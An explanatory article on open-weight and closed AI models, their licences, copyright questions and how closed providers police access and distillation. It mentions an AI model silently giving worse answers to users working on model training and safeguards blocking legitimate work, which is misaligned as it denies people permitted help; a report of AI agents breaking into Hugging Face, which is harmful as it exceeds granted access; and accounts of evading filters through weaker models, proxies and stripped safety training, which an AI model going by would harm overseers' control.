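# Open-weight and closed AI models: licences, national security and limits on access

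## What open-weight and closed models are

An open-weight AI model has trained parameters, or weights, that anyone can download. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, so people can use the model only through a service such as a chatbot or an API, which lets customers' software send requests to a model that someone else runs. The Kimi models from Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, are open-weight, while the Claude models from the American company Anthropic are closed. Whether a model is open-weight or closed largely determines who can run, alter or stop it, and companies and governments argued publicly over this choice in 2026.

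### Weights, training and use

A language model is a neural network, made of many layers of small processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength. A unit multiplies the numbers that reach it by the weights of their connections, adds up the products and passes a result to the next layer. An algorithm sets the weights during training. The network predicts the next piece of a text, and the algorithm compares the prediction with the real text and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

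The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific survey that more than 100 experts helped to write, estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Most of the computing goes into pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and gives the model its general knowledge. In post-training, developers fine-tune the model by training it further on smaller sets of examples and rewarding the answers they want. They also teach it to refuse dangerous requests at this stage.

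Once training ends, the weights stay fixed. To answer a question, a computer turns the words into numbers, runs them through the layers and turns the output back into words. This takes the weights, a description of the network's architecture and a program to do the arithmetic. Training the weights is expensive, but the result is a file that others can copy. In *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, the programmer Willison (2026) reports that the file for Moonshot's Kimi K3 holds 2.8 trillion parameters in 1.56 terabytes, or just over half a byte per parameter.

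A file of model weights is only one part of a chatbot. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat window, web access and content filters. Someone who downloads weights gets only the model and decides whether to add any of the other parts.

### What a downloaded file allows

An API customer sends requests to a model that runs on the provider's machines under the provider's rules. Someone who holds the weights controls how the model runs, and can use it on a computer disconnected from the internet to process material that must not leave the building. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, count this control among Beijing's reasons for favouring open weights, because it lets government, financial and military users work on classified data and prevents foreign providers from cutting them off.

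A researcher with the weights can also record what each layer computes while the model answers, whereas an API customer sees mostly the output text. But AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* points out that a company with only the weights cannot identify the training sources, check them for bias or assess its exposure to copyright claims.

Anyone who holds a model's weights can also fine-tune it, which costs far less than the original training. LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the original weights unchanged, can adapt a general model to a special task in hours on one high-end chip. Bengio and colleagues list minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking as uses of fine-tuning, but warn that malicious users can also use it to remove a model's safety training. People who alter a model can then share the new version. Cheung and Wang report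 more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models.

Finally, anyone who holds a model's weights can keep using it. In June 2026 Anthropic retired two Claude models from its API, and every application that relied on them had to switch to another model or stop working, AI Central reported. Companies that ran open-weight models on their own machines faced no such deadline.

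All of this requires suitable hardware. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, lists 64 or more AI chips in its set-up for serving Kimi K3 and describes the model as open but too expensive for most people who have it to run. Meta's Muse Spark, with 816 billion parameters, needs far less hardware and can run on two Apple desktop computers, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. People without suitable machines can use a host, a company that runs open weights on its own servers and sells access. Amazon's cloud business began hosting two OpenAI models in August 2025, as Amazon's *OpenAI open weight models available today on AWS* announced. A host's customer depends on a service much as an API customer does, but several hosts can offer the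 same weights, so the customer can switch hosts and keep the model.

### Degrees of openness

Bengio and colleagues describe seven levels of access, from models that only their developer can use to models that anyone can use, study and rebuild. Four levels are enough for most purposes.

| Degree | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Service only | Answers, through an app or an API | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) |
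| Limited access | Some control over the model, such as fine-tuning through the API, but no file | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Weights | A file to download, run and alter | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) |
| Weights with data and code | The file, the training data and the programs that produced it | K2 Horizon (IFM) |

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues used GPT-5 as their example of fine-tuning through an API. In this kind of fine-tuning, the customer supplies the training examples, and the developer trains the model and keeps the altered weights.

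IFM, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, released the K2 Horizon family of six models on 3 September 2026. It included the training data, the code and versions of the models saved during training, so that researchers can retrace the work, according to CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*. The American institute Ai2 takes a similar approach. Its *Olmo 3*, of November 2025, lets users trace the model back to its training data. On 30 November 2026 Ai2 added five very small models, which its *Introducing Olmicro* describes as fully open. Models released this completely are still much smaller than the largest open-weight models. The biggest K2 Horizon model has 375 billion parameters, less than a seventh of Kimi K3's total.

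Companies and journalists often call any downloadable model "open source", but the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the accepted definition of open-source software, has a stricter standard. Its Open Source AI Definition, which dates from October 2024 (Toscano, 2025, *State of the Source at ATO 2025*), requires four freedoms: to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. Weights alone are not enough to provide these freedoms, so the developer must also publish the complete code for training and running the system, and enough detail about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

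The definition allows a developer who cannot share some of the data to provide a full description of its origin, scope, selection and processing instead. Mozilla counted 16 notable open releases up to 1 September 2026, two days before K2 Horizon appeared, and Tom's Hardware reports that none of them met the data requirement. "Open-weight" is therefore the accurate name for nearly all the models in the present dispute.

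### Releases since 2019

OpenAI at first published its language models' weights. In 2019 it released GPT-2 in stages, with the largest version last, because it worried about misuse. According to PYMNTS's *Meta Adds 'Multimodal' Models to Its Llama AI Stable*, it turned to proprietary models after Microsoft invested $1 billion in it. It then published no language model's weights for six years.

Meta became the leading publisher instead. It launched Llama in 2023 and Llama 2 that July. Llama 2 was free for many users, but its licence was too restrictive for the Open Source Initiative, according to SoylentNews' *Meta's AI research head wants open source licensing to change*. By March 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was claiming a billion downloads.

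By then the lead was passing to China. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, released R1, a model that works through a problem in written steps before it answers. OpenAI had announced its first model of this kind, o1, only four months earlier, according to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* (2025), and R1 matched it on several tests. Investors were alarmed, and the chipmaker Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss in American stock market history. Other Chinese companies changed course. Baidu, whose chief executive had been among China's strongest advocates of closed models, released the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, *Beyond DeepSeek*, 2025). In August 2025 OpenAI returned to open weights with a pair of models called gpt-oss.

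Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and uploaded the weights on 27 July. It released Kimi K3.1 Pro through its API on 23 October and made the weights downloadable on 4 November, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. During those gaps of eleven and twelve days, Moonshot faced no competition from other companies hosting the same model. The research firm RedMonk finds that delays between launching a model and releasing its weights have grown longer across the industry, and that the reason has shifted from safety review towards commercial judgement, according to *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026) from the Japanese news site @IT.

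Companies differ in whether they publish their models' weights, and some release both open-weight and closed models. OpenAI and Google publish the weights of some models but keep their strongest closed, while Anthropic only sells access to its models. Alibaba publishes most of the Qwen family but has sold some of its largest models only as a service. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, keeps its Doubao models closed, while DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) publish the weights of their flagship models. In the United States, Nvidia, IBM and the start-ups Arcee, Poolside and Thinking Machines publish weights. Meta switched to a closed model with Muse Spark, then released an open-weight version on 15 October 2026. Amazon released Ergo, its first open-weight model, on 1 December, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter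 model*.

### Why companies publish weights or keep them

A company that publishes a model's weights gives away something expensive and hopes to earn the money back elsewhere. Zhipu's flagship model was closed in 2024, but R1 changed its leaders' minds. In an interview quoted by Cheung and Wang, Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, said that publishing a model makes a company famous, and that some of the people it reaches then pay for the API or for other work: "You need to expand the cake first and then take a bite of it." Li also cited trust, saying that a Chinese company that offered only a service would not get into the American market at all, because "people just don't accept your API".

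Other publishers sell something that a popular model makes more valuable. Alibaba hopes that Qwen's users will rent its cloud servers. DeepSeek has reportedly installed its models on the premises of Chinese public bodies. IBM sells consulting and software around its Granite models. Nvidia sells the chips that most models run on, so it gains from free models whoever makes them. This helps to explain its investments in the open-weight start-ups Poolside, Thinking Machines and Reflection AI, which Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China* reports. Amazon offers Ergo for download and rents it out on processors it designed.

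It is doubtful whether releasing weights is profitable. Meinhardt and colleagues judged in December 2025 that the long-term viability of the Chinese companies' strategies was uncertain. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 were open-weight. Yet closed providers took 96% of the revenue from models there between May and September 2025. The two figures are from about a year apart and can't be combined into a single ratio, but the second shows how much revenue a company with a strong model could lose by releasing its weights. Alibaba's staff reportedly disagreed about this in January 2026, when the technical team wanted to release weights in full and managers gave higher priority to API income.

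Revenue gives OpenAI and Anthropic an even stronger reason to keep their models closed. Google and Meta can fund models from advertising, but RedMonk argues that OpenAI and Anthropic must sell access at a profit to justify valuations near a trillion dollars. If they published their best weights, any host with enough chips could offer the same models at a lower price.

They also cite safety. A provider that runs its own model can monitor how people use it. Anthropic found accounts using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, banned and reported them, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The developer of a downloaded model may never learn of such use. The case shows that a provider can detect and stop misuse, but not how much safety influences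 the decision to keep a model closed. Anthropic also has a financial reason to keep its models closed, just as Nvidia's sales give it a financial reason to support open models publicly.

### Publication cannot be undone

The provider of a closed model can correct a fault for every user at once, suspend a customer or switch the model off. It keeps this control only as long as the model's weights stay secret, because anyone who stole them could do whatever someone who downloads an open-weight model can do. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such a theft up to December 2025.

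The developer of an open-weight model gives up these powers on the day of release. Hugging Face and similar sites can take a model down, which deters casual users, but anyone who saved a copy can keep running it or post it elsewhere. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone adopt it. The developer therefore has to take its precautions before release. Moonshot, for instance, removed cybersecurity data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse, and accepted that the model would be weaker in that field.

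A developer can publish a closed model's weights later, as Meta could with Muse Spark. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot make that model closed, though it can keep its next one closed.

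## What licences on open weights allow and forbid

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can no longer switch the model off. The main control it keeps is the licence, a legal permission that usually comes with conditions. Some developers ask only that people who pass on the weights include a copyright notice. Others exclude large companies, forbid certain uses or ask for a share of what companies earn from hosting the model. In 2026 Google dropped most of its conditions, while Moonshot added one aimed at hosting companies.

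### Permissive licences

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote the MIT licence for software in the 1980s. It lets anyone use, copy, modify and sell the material free of charge, provided that every copy includes the copyright notice and the licence text. It also disclaims warranty and liability. DeepSeek publishes its models on terms of this kind, so cloud companies can sell access to them whatever their revenue, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. Z.ai was also using the MIT licence in mid-2025.

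Apache 2.0, which the Apache Software Foundation published in 2004, is longer but gives much the same freedom. Anyone who passes on a modified file must mark the changes, and the licence gives no right to use the developer's trademarks. Its main addition is a patent licence. A patent can cover a method, so someone with permission to copy a file might still infringe a patent by running it. Each contributor therefore gives users a free and permanent licence to any of its own patents that its contribution would otherwise infringe. A user who sues anyone, claiming that the work infringes a patent, loses this licence. Patent holders who did not contribute can still sue. The MIT licence does not mention patents, and lawyers disagree about how much protection its general permission implies.

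Both licences were made for software, but a model release also includes weights and sometimes training data. Hugging Face's *Why We Built the OpenMDW License* argues that neither they nor the more restrictive licences suit how people combine and share these parts. The Linux Foundation, which supports shared software projects, developed OpenMDW (Open Model, Data & Weights) with Amazon, Meta, IBM, Microsoft and others as a single permissive licence for everything in a release. Users can sell the model, alter it and keep their changes private. If they pass it on, they must include the licence and notices. Version 1.1 came out on 28 May 2026, and Nvidia plans to use it for future releases in four model families, including its Nemotron language models, according to the Linux Foundation.

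A model released under one licence can still include parts covered by others. Dolan, in *For Approval*, submitted version 1.1 of OpenMDW to the Open Source Initiative on behalf of the Linux Foundation. During the review, Fontana (2026), in *For Approval*, of the software company Red Hat, pointed to Nvidia's Nemotron-Parse 2.0. Nvidia applies OpenMDW to the model and its configuration files but a different licence to the tokenizer, which splits text into pieces for the model. The release also installs third-party software with its own licences. A company that wants to use the model has to read all of these licences. Fontana had looked at only two OpenMDW releases, too few to show how common the problem is.

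### Meta's terms for Llama 4

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) allows commercial use without a fee. However, a company needs separate permission, which Meta can refuse at its sole discretion, if its products and those of its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly users in the calendar month before the release on 5 April 2025. Because the date is fixed, a company that later grows past 700 million users keeps its rights. Meta had used the same threshold for Llama 2 in July 2023. Fortune (2023) described it as a little-noticed clause that locked out rivals, and discussed TikTok's owner, ByteDance, as one of them.

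Smaller companies have duties too. Anyone who distributes Llama 4, or offers a product or service that contains it, must supply a copy of the licence agreement and prominently display "Built with Llama". The licence allows distillation, but anyone who uses Llama 4 or its outputs to train another model, and then releases that model, must begin its name with "Llama". Users own the changes they make to Llama 4.

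A user who sues Meta or anyone else, claiming that Llama 4 or its outputs infringe the user's intellectual property, loses the whole licence. For example, a publisher that sued Meta because Llama 4's outputs copied its articles would have to stop using the model. The equivalent clause in Apache 2.0 covers only patent suits and ends only the patent licence.

The agreement also binds users to Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which forbids spam, fake reviews, impersonation, passing off the model's output as human work, military uses and weapons development. The policy requires companies to tell their users about known dangers of their AI systems. Its final clause grants no rights in Llama 4's multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, to people who live in the European Union or companies with their principal place of business there. Both models that Meta released in April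 2025 were multimodal, so the clause excluded European developers from the entire release. Europeans could still use products that companies elsewhere had built with the models.

### Bans on listed uses, and Google's change of course

BigScience, an international research project, attached a list of forbidden uses to its BLOOM language model in 2022, before Meta did the same, and required anyone who passed the model on to impose the same limits. Google took a similar approach with its Gemma models from 2024. Its *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* bars people from using the models to generate content that infringes other people's rights or to help with dangerous or illegal activities. Google reserves the right to update the policy, so a company that builds a product on a Gemma model accepts restrictions that may change later.

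Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which still apply to the models before Gemma 4, show how a developer tries to apply such limits to later recipients of the weights. Anyone who shares a Gemma model must include the use limits as an enforceable term in their agreement with the recipient. Under the terms, sharing includes running the model for others through an API, so hosts have the same duty.

Under Gemma's terms, Google claims no rights in the text the model produces, and a novelist could publish it without restriction. But if someone uses that text to train another model to perform like Gemma, the new model counts as a derivative and is subject to the same use limits.

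Google gave this up with Gemma 4, which it released under Apache 2.0 on 2 April 2026. By then people had downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times and made over 100,000 variants. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) says the change makes the terms clearer, because developers no longer have to work through "prescriptive terms of service". A second announcement, also called *Gemma 4*, attributes the change to feedback from developers.

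Competition probably mattered as well. A year earlier Willison (2026), in *7 posts tagged “janky-licenses”*, had argued that Llama's licence was becoming a liability for Meta. Developers could now choose strong models from DeepSeek, Qwen and others, so even a mild restriction might lead them to pick another model. The same reasoning applied to Gemma. Google lost its contractual grounds for objecting to how people use Gemma 4 when it changed the licence. It cannot withdraw the permission, because Apache 2.0 grants are irrevocable for anyone who keeps to the terms, and it could attach stricter terms only to a later model.

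### Charging the hosts

Moonshot began with an almost permissive licence. ScanCode LicenseDB's *Modified MIT License* reproduces the July 2025 text for Kimi K2, which is the MIT licence with one extra sentence. That sentence requires any commercial product or service with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to prominently display "Kimi K2" on its user interface. Moonshot used the same sentence for Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, with the new name. Companies above either threshold pay no fee for this, but they have to tell customers whose model they are using.

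In July 2026, Moonshot AI kept the display duty for Kimi K3 and added a condition for any company that runs a "Model as a Service" business, meaning one that lets customers use or fine-tune a language model with meaningful control over the inputs, settings or training data. If such a company and its affiliates have more than $20 million in total revenue over any 12 consecutive months, it must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 for any commercial purpose. The licence sets no price and does not oblige Moonshot to agree.

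The threshold counts all of the group's revenue, including revenue from unrelated products. In *Kimi's Tightrope*, Graham and Xu call $20 million "comically low" and conclude that almost every cloud company that resells models will have to negotiate. They expect Moonshot to take a share of the hosts' revenue. Previously, a host could profit from a Kimi model without paying Moonshot, which had paid to train it.

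A company that builds K3 into particular features of its own product, or merely relays requests to a model that someone else hosts, does not count as a Model as a Service business. Neither condition applies to customers who reach K3 through Moonshot's own products or its certified partners, or to internal use. But internal use excludes any use that makes the model's outputs available to third parties, so a large host that used K3 to draft reports for its clients could not rely on this exemption.

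Moonshot kept both conditions for Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Metro Libre. The name that large products must display is now "Kimi K3.1-Pro".

Other companies have set similar limits. Meta's licence for the open version of Muse Spark requires businesses with more than $20 million in yearly revenue to sign a commercial agreement before they sell access to the model, Financial Express reports. The French company Mistral went further in December 2025 with its licence for Devstral 2, a coding model with 123 billion parameters. That licence gives no rights to companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue, even for internal use.

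Both companies licensed smaller models more permissively. Mistral released the 24-billion-parameter Devstral Small 2 under Apache 2.0, and Meta used the same licence for the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). A small model can attract developers without much reducing its maker's income, whereas a host selling access to a company's best model competes with the company's own API.

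MiniMax (2026), another Chinese developer, restricts its M2.7 model more heavily. The licence gives MIT-style permission for non-commercial purposes only, and commercial use requires prior written authorisation. The boundary of commercial use can be unclear. In Hugging Face's *license* discussion for M2.7, one user asked whether using the model to help write a commercial application would require permission, even though the user would be selling the application and not the model. The answer affects a large share of potential users because people use M2.7 to write code.

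TMTPost's *免费的代价* ("The price of free") argues from the cases of Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax that Chinese companies are turning open licences into a way to charge for their models abroad. Moonshot's and MiniMax's terms support this, but DeepSeek's remain permissive.

### The terms side by side

| Model and licence | Commercial use and size limits | Attribution | Banned uses | Outputs and derived models |
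|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (MIT) | Free at any size | Keep the notice with copies | None listed | No conditions on outputs; derived models allowed |
| Gemma 4 (Apache 2.0) | Free at any size | Keep notices and mark changes | None listed | No conditions on outputs; derived models allowed |
| Nemotron-Parse 2.0 (OpenMDW 1.1, tokenizer separate) | Free at any size | Keep the licence and notices | None listed | No duty to publish derived models |
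| Earlier Gemma models (Gemma terms) | Free at any size | Include the terms and a notice | Google's list, which may change | Outputs free; use limits cover derived and distilled models |
| Llama 4 (Meta's licence) | Permission needed above 700 million monthly users at release | "Built with Llama" | Meta's list; no rights for EU-based developers | Users own their changes; names of derived models begin with "Llama" |
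| Kimi K2.5 (modified MIT) | Free at any size | Display the name above 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | None listed | Display duty covers derived models |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot's licence) | Agreement needed for model-access businesses above $20 million in 12 months | Same thresholds as K2.5 | None listed, but use must be lawful | Both conditions cover derived models |

The conditions in the last four licences keep them from meeting the Open Source Initiative's standard. These conditions also matter in the European Union, whose AI law exempts models under a free and open-source licence from some of its rules.

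Suppose an American company with $25 million in yearly revenue and 5 million monthly users hosts models and sells access to them through an API. It can start offering an MIT-licensed model at once without paying the developer. The licence requires copies of the model to include the copyright notice, but this hardly affects the company because its customers receive only the model's answers, not a copy of the weights.

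It can also offer Llama 4 without a fee, since its 5 million users are far below 700 million, but it must display "Built with Llama", supply the agreement and follow the acceptable-use policy. If the same company had its principal place of business in Paris, it would have no right to run the multimodal models.

For Kimi K3, the host needs a signed agreement with Moonshot before it begins, because it sells access to the model and its annual revenue of $25 million exceeds the limit of $20 million over 12 months. It does not have to display the name "Kimi K3", because its revenue is about $2.1 million a month and both display thresholds are far higher. If the company sold accounting software with a K3-based assistant instead of access to the model, it would not need an agreement. A host with $15 million in revenue would need an agreement if a sister company earned another $10 million.

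People who use an open-weight model through a hosting company may have fewer rights than people who download the weights. Databricks, an American data company that offers Kimi models to its customers, forbids them to use the outputs to build or improve any product or AI system that competes with the Kimi models. Moonshot's public licence for K3 does not ban this. A customer who wants to distil K3 therefore has to read the host's terms as well as the developer's.

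### Copyright and contract

A developer suing a user over one of these licences must first show that it owns something the user needed permission to copy. Copyright clearly protects the code and documentation in a release, but it may not protect the weights.

American copyright law requires a human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court upheld the US Copyright Office's refusal to register an image whose owner had named a machine as its only author. A training algorithm sets a model's weights, and no engineer chooses any of the billions of values. The cost of training does not help the developer, because the Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural* (1991) that hard work without originality does not qualify for copyright. A developer could reply that its staff chose the training data, designed the network and decided which answers to reward, much as a photographer chooses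 the subject, lens and light before the camera records the image. It is debatable how much those choices show in the finished weights.

Other kinds of intellectual property fit weights poorly. Trade secret law can protect a closed model's weights, but a developer that publishes them gives up that protection. European law has a separate right for databases that took a substantial investment, but it protects investment in collecting existing data, not in creating new data, and training looks more like creation.

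If copyright does not cover the weights, it matters whether a licence is a permission or a contract. The MIT licence and Moonshot's K3 licence give permission with conditions, and someone who needs no permission to copy the weights could argue that the conditions never applied. Meta and Google wrote their licences as agreements. A person accepts Meta's by clicking "I Accept" or by using the model, and Google's terms also take effect on use. Such a contract can bind the person who accepted it even if nobody owns the weights.

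A contract binds only the parties to it. If someone reposts the weights without the terms, a later downloader may never have agreed to them. American courts more readily enforce terms that a user clicked to accept than terms that a user supposedly accepted just by using a product. Google therefore required everyone who shared the earlier Gemma models to impose the limits on the next recipient.

Contract claims can also fail when the claimant does not own the material. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), a federal appeals court rejected a claim by Genius, a lyrics website whose terms forbade commercial copying, because federal copyright law displaced it. Genius did not own the copyright in the lyrics. A developer without copyright in its weights could face the same defence.

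Copyright and contract claims also lead to different remedies. A copyright owner can ask a court to stop the copying, and in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) another American appeals court confirmed that this can apply when someone ignores the conditions of an open-source software licence. A successful contract claim usually brings compensation for a loss. Moonshot could cite the fee that a host avoided as its loss, but a developer would find it harder to put a price on a missing credit for a model it gave away.

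### Detecting a breach, and the Cursor case

Neither Llama 4's licence nor Kimi K3's lets the developer inspect a user's computers or accounts, so developers have to notice breaches from outside, and some conditions are easier to check than others. Companies that host a model are easy to find because they advertise. On the day Moonshot released K3's weights, Willison found seven providers offering the model on OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own prices. Moonshot could compare such a list with its signed agreements, though it might still struggle to establish a private company's revenue. But a developer has almost no way to find a company that uses a model only on its own machines, or one that fine-tunes it and sells the result under a new name.

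In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that sells a programming tool, began selling a fine-tuned Kimi model under the name Composer 2 without mentioning Moonshot. A user then found an identifier in the tool's traffic that pointed to Kimi K2.5. Cursor confirmed that it had started from K2.5 and continued the training itself, and one of its founders said it was a mistake not to mention this. Moonshot said that Cursor had used the model through the host Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial arrangement.

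K2.5's licence requires any product with more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently, and this also applies to products that use derived models. Cursor announced in November 2025 that its revenue had passed $1 billion a year, or about $83 million a month. Under the public terms, Cursor should have shown the name "Kimi K2.5" on its interface, unless the arrangement with Fireworks replaced those terms.

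Cursor acknowledged its source within days because it had a reputation to protect and the evidence was public. But that evidence was a label that Cursor could easily have changed. Nobody went to court, so the case did not test whether the display duty is legally enforceable. Moonshot's K3 licence now addresses this situation by exempting anyone who uses the model through a certified partner from both conditions.

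### Why a ban on weapons use binds mainly honest firms

A person who plans to make a biological weapon with a downloaded model already risks a long prison sentence, and the risk that the developer will terminate the licence and sue adds little to that. They can also download the model under a false name and run it offline, where the developer cannot monitor its use. Llama 4's licence requires users to delete the model if Meta terminates the agreement, but Meta would first have to identify the user. Google's terms for the earlier Gemma models reserve a right to restrict improper use "remotely or otherwise", but this is of little use against a computer with no internet connection.

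Licences are equally hard to enforce against foreign armed forces. In 2024 Chinese researchers, some of them at an academy of the People's Liberation Army, described a military intelligence tool they had built on an early Llama model. Meta's policy forbade military use, and the company called the work unauthorised, but it had no practical way to stop the researchers.

In November 2024 Meta announced that American government agencies and defence contractors could use Llama for national security work. Chinese military researchers could ignore the earlier ban on such work, but it was a real obstacle for these organisations, which have lawyers, public contracts and assets that a court can seize. Use restrictions usually bind people whom the developer can identify and sue, who are rarely the people it most fears will misuse the model.

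There is still a case for such clauses, because businesses can do harm too, for instance by selling surveillance tools or automated scams that are legal, or barely policed, where they operate. A ban gives a company's lawyers a reason to reject such a product, a host clear grounds to drop a customer, and the developer a basis for asking Hugging Face to remove an altered model built for a forbidden purpose. Where hosts must pass the limits on, as with the earlier Gemma models, a ban can apply to many customers who have never dealt with the developer.

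The burden of a broad ban falls on the same law-abiding users. A laboratory studying defences against a toxin may not know whether the ban covers its work, and may choose another model to be safe. The uncertainty is greater if the developer can change the list of banned uses at any time. These drawbacks are worth accepting if the developer mainly wants to influence companies, but a ban provides very little protection against a determined criminal.

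K3's licence has no such list and requires only that users obey applicable laws and regulations. An arms manufacturer that may lawfully build a targeting system can therefore use K3 to do so without asking Moonshot, but it would need Meta's consent to use Llama 4.

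## How closed providers control access, and the dispute over distillation

A closed provider sets conditions of use, as Meta does in its licence for Llama. But it also runs the model, so it can turn customers away, screen their requests and close their accounts. These controls fail when the provider does not know who its customers are. In 2026 Anthropic accused Chinese AI companies of using false accounts to collect Claude's answers and then training their own models on them, a practice called distillation.

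### What the terms control

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) are a contract between the company and individual users, while businesses accept separate commercial terms. OpenAI requires business customers to keep minors off its services unless a parent or guardian consents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google limit service to listed countries, and mainland China is on none of the lists.

Anthropic also restricts access based on who owns a customer. Citing national security, it refuses to sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, according to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Since September 2025 it has turned away any business more than half owned by companies based in an excluded country, even if the business itself is based elsewhere.

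Closed providers' terms forbid many of the same uses as Meta's policy for Llama, including weapons development, and also protect the provider's business. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* bar customers from using Claude to build a competing product or train a competing model, and from reselling access. OpenAI's *Business Terms* ban "model extraction or stealing attacks" and, with some exceptions, using outputs to develop competing models. Google's Gemini API terms contain a similar ban on competing models.

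Anthropic's and OpenAI's customers own the answers they receive, because each company assigns them whatever rights it has in the output, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms* and *OpenAI Business Terms*. A consultancy can therefore sell a report that Claude wrote, but it is not allowed to use the text to train a rival to Claude.

A provider can also release a model to a few customers first. Because of the risk of cyberattacks, Anthropic initially gave its Mythos models only to a few selected organisations, whose use it could monitor, according to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026). In June 2026, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a model of the same class with strict filters.

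### How Anthropic monitors use, and five cases from biology

Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a two-stage filter. A small program that needs little computing power handles most conversations and passes doubtful ones to a stronger program. Investigators then examine suspicious accounts and look for others connected to them. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyberattacks.

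Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes biological misuse that the company found on its service. In May 2026 a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed making the chikungunya virus, which causes severe pain and fever, spread more easily and evade immunity. Such work can help vaccine developers, but Anthropic investigated further because the application named a military research institute as the site.

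It traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform sent its traffic through American servers and used a service that keeps no record of conversations. When Claude refused a request, the platform could pass it to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts and alerted other AI companies and governments. The operator was back within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities.

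In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting bird flu to mammals. Filters on the stronger models blocked the subject, so the researcher used two of Anthropic's weakest models, which mainly helped with clerical work, planning and data analysis. In the third case, a customer of a reseller used Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. The filters allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins. The filters mostly allowed this work because Anthropic had designed them to stop novices from making known biological weapons.

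Anthropic does not allege that any of these scientists meant harm, and it withheld their names and countries, so outsiders cannot judge how dangerous the projects were. It reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The cases are better evidence about monitoring than about an imminent attack. Anthropic could trace a single request to a whole platform, but banning the accounts did not keep the operator out. It concluded that filters cannot reliably identify a biologist's intentions, and that it should offer the most advanced biological capabilities only to vetted users.

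### False accounts and resellers

Rules about countries and owners work only if the provider knows who is using an account. Resellers known as proxy services open accounts with false identities, stolen bank cards or stolen API keys, and sell access to people the provider excludes. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed its customers' traffic, which made any single customer harder to detect. Anthropic now requires some suspicious users to prove their identity and bans those who fail. Someone who stole a closed model's weights would escape all these controls.

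### The provider's power over lawful customers

A provider can use the same controls on people who have broken no rule. Anthropic's contract lets it suspend a business customer's service without liability, ConductAtlas reports. A provider can also change what the customer gets. When Anthropic released Fable 5, the model gave worse answers to some users who asked for help with training advanced language models, without telling them. After a backlash, an Anthropic spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) that the company had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

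Anthropic kept the restriction but began telling such users that it was switching them to the weaker Opus 4.8. Other filters also made errors. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade, a fault that Anthropic fixed within days. According to CBS News, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Claude's safeguards wrongly flagged Hugging Face's investigation as an attack and blocked it, so its staff used open-weight models instead. Customers' access also depends on the provider's government, which issued an order against Anthropic's models in June 2026.

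### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer writes many prompts covering the skills it wants the student to have, such as fixing software bugs. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, preferably with the reasoning that led to them. It then removes the poor answers and fine-tunes the student on the rest. The student learns to predict the teacher's text the same way it learned to predict ordinary text.

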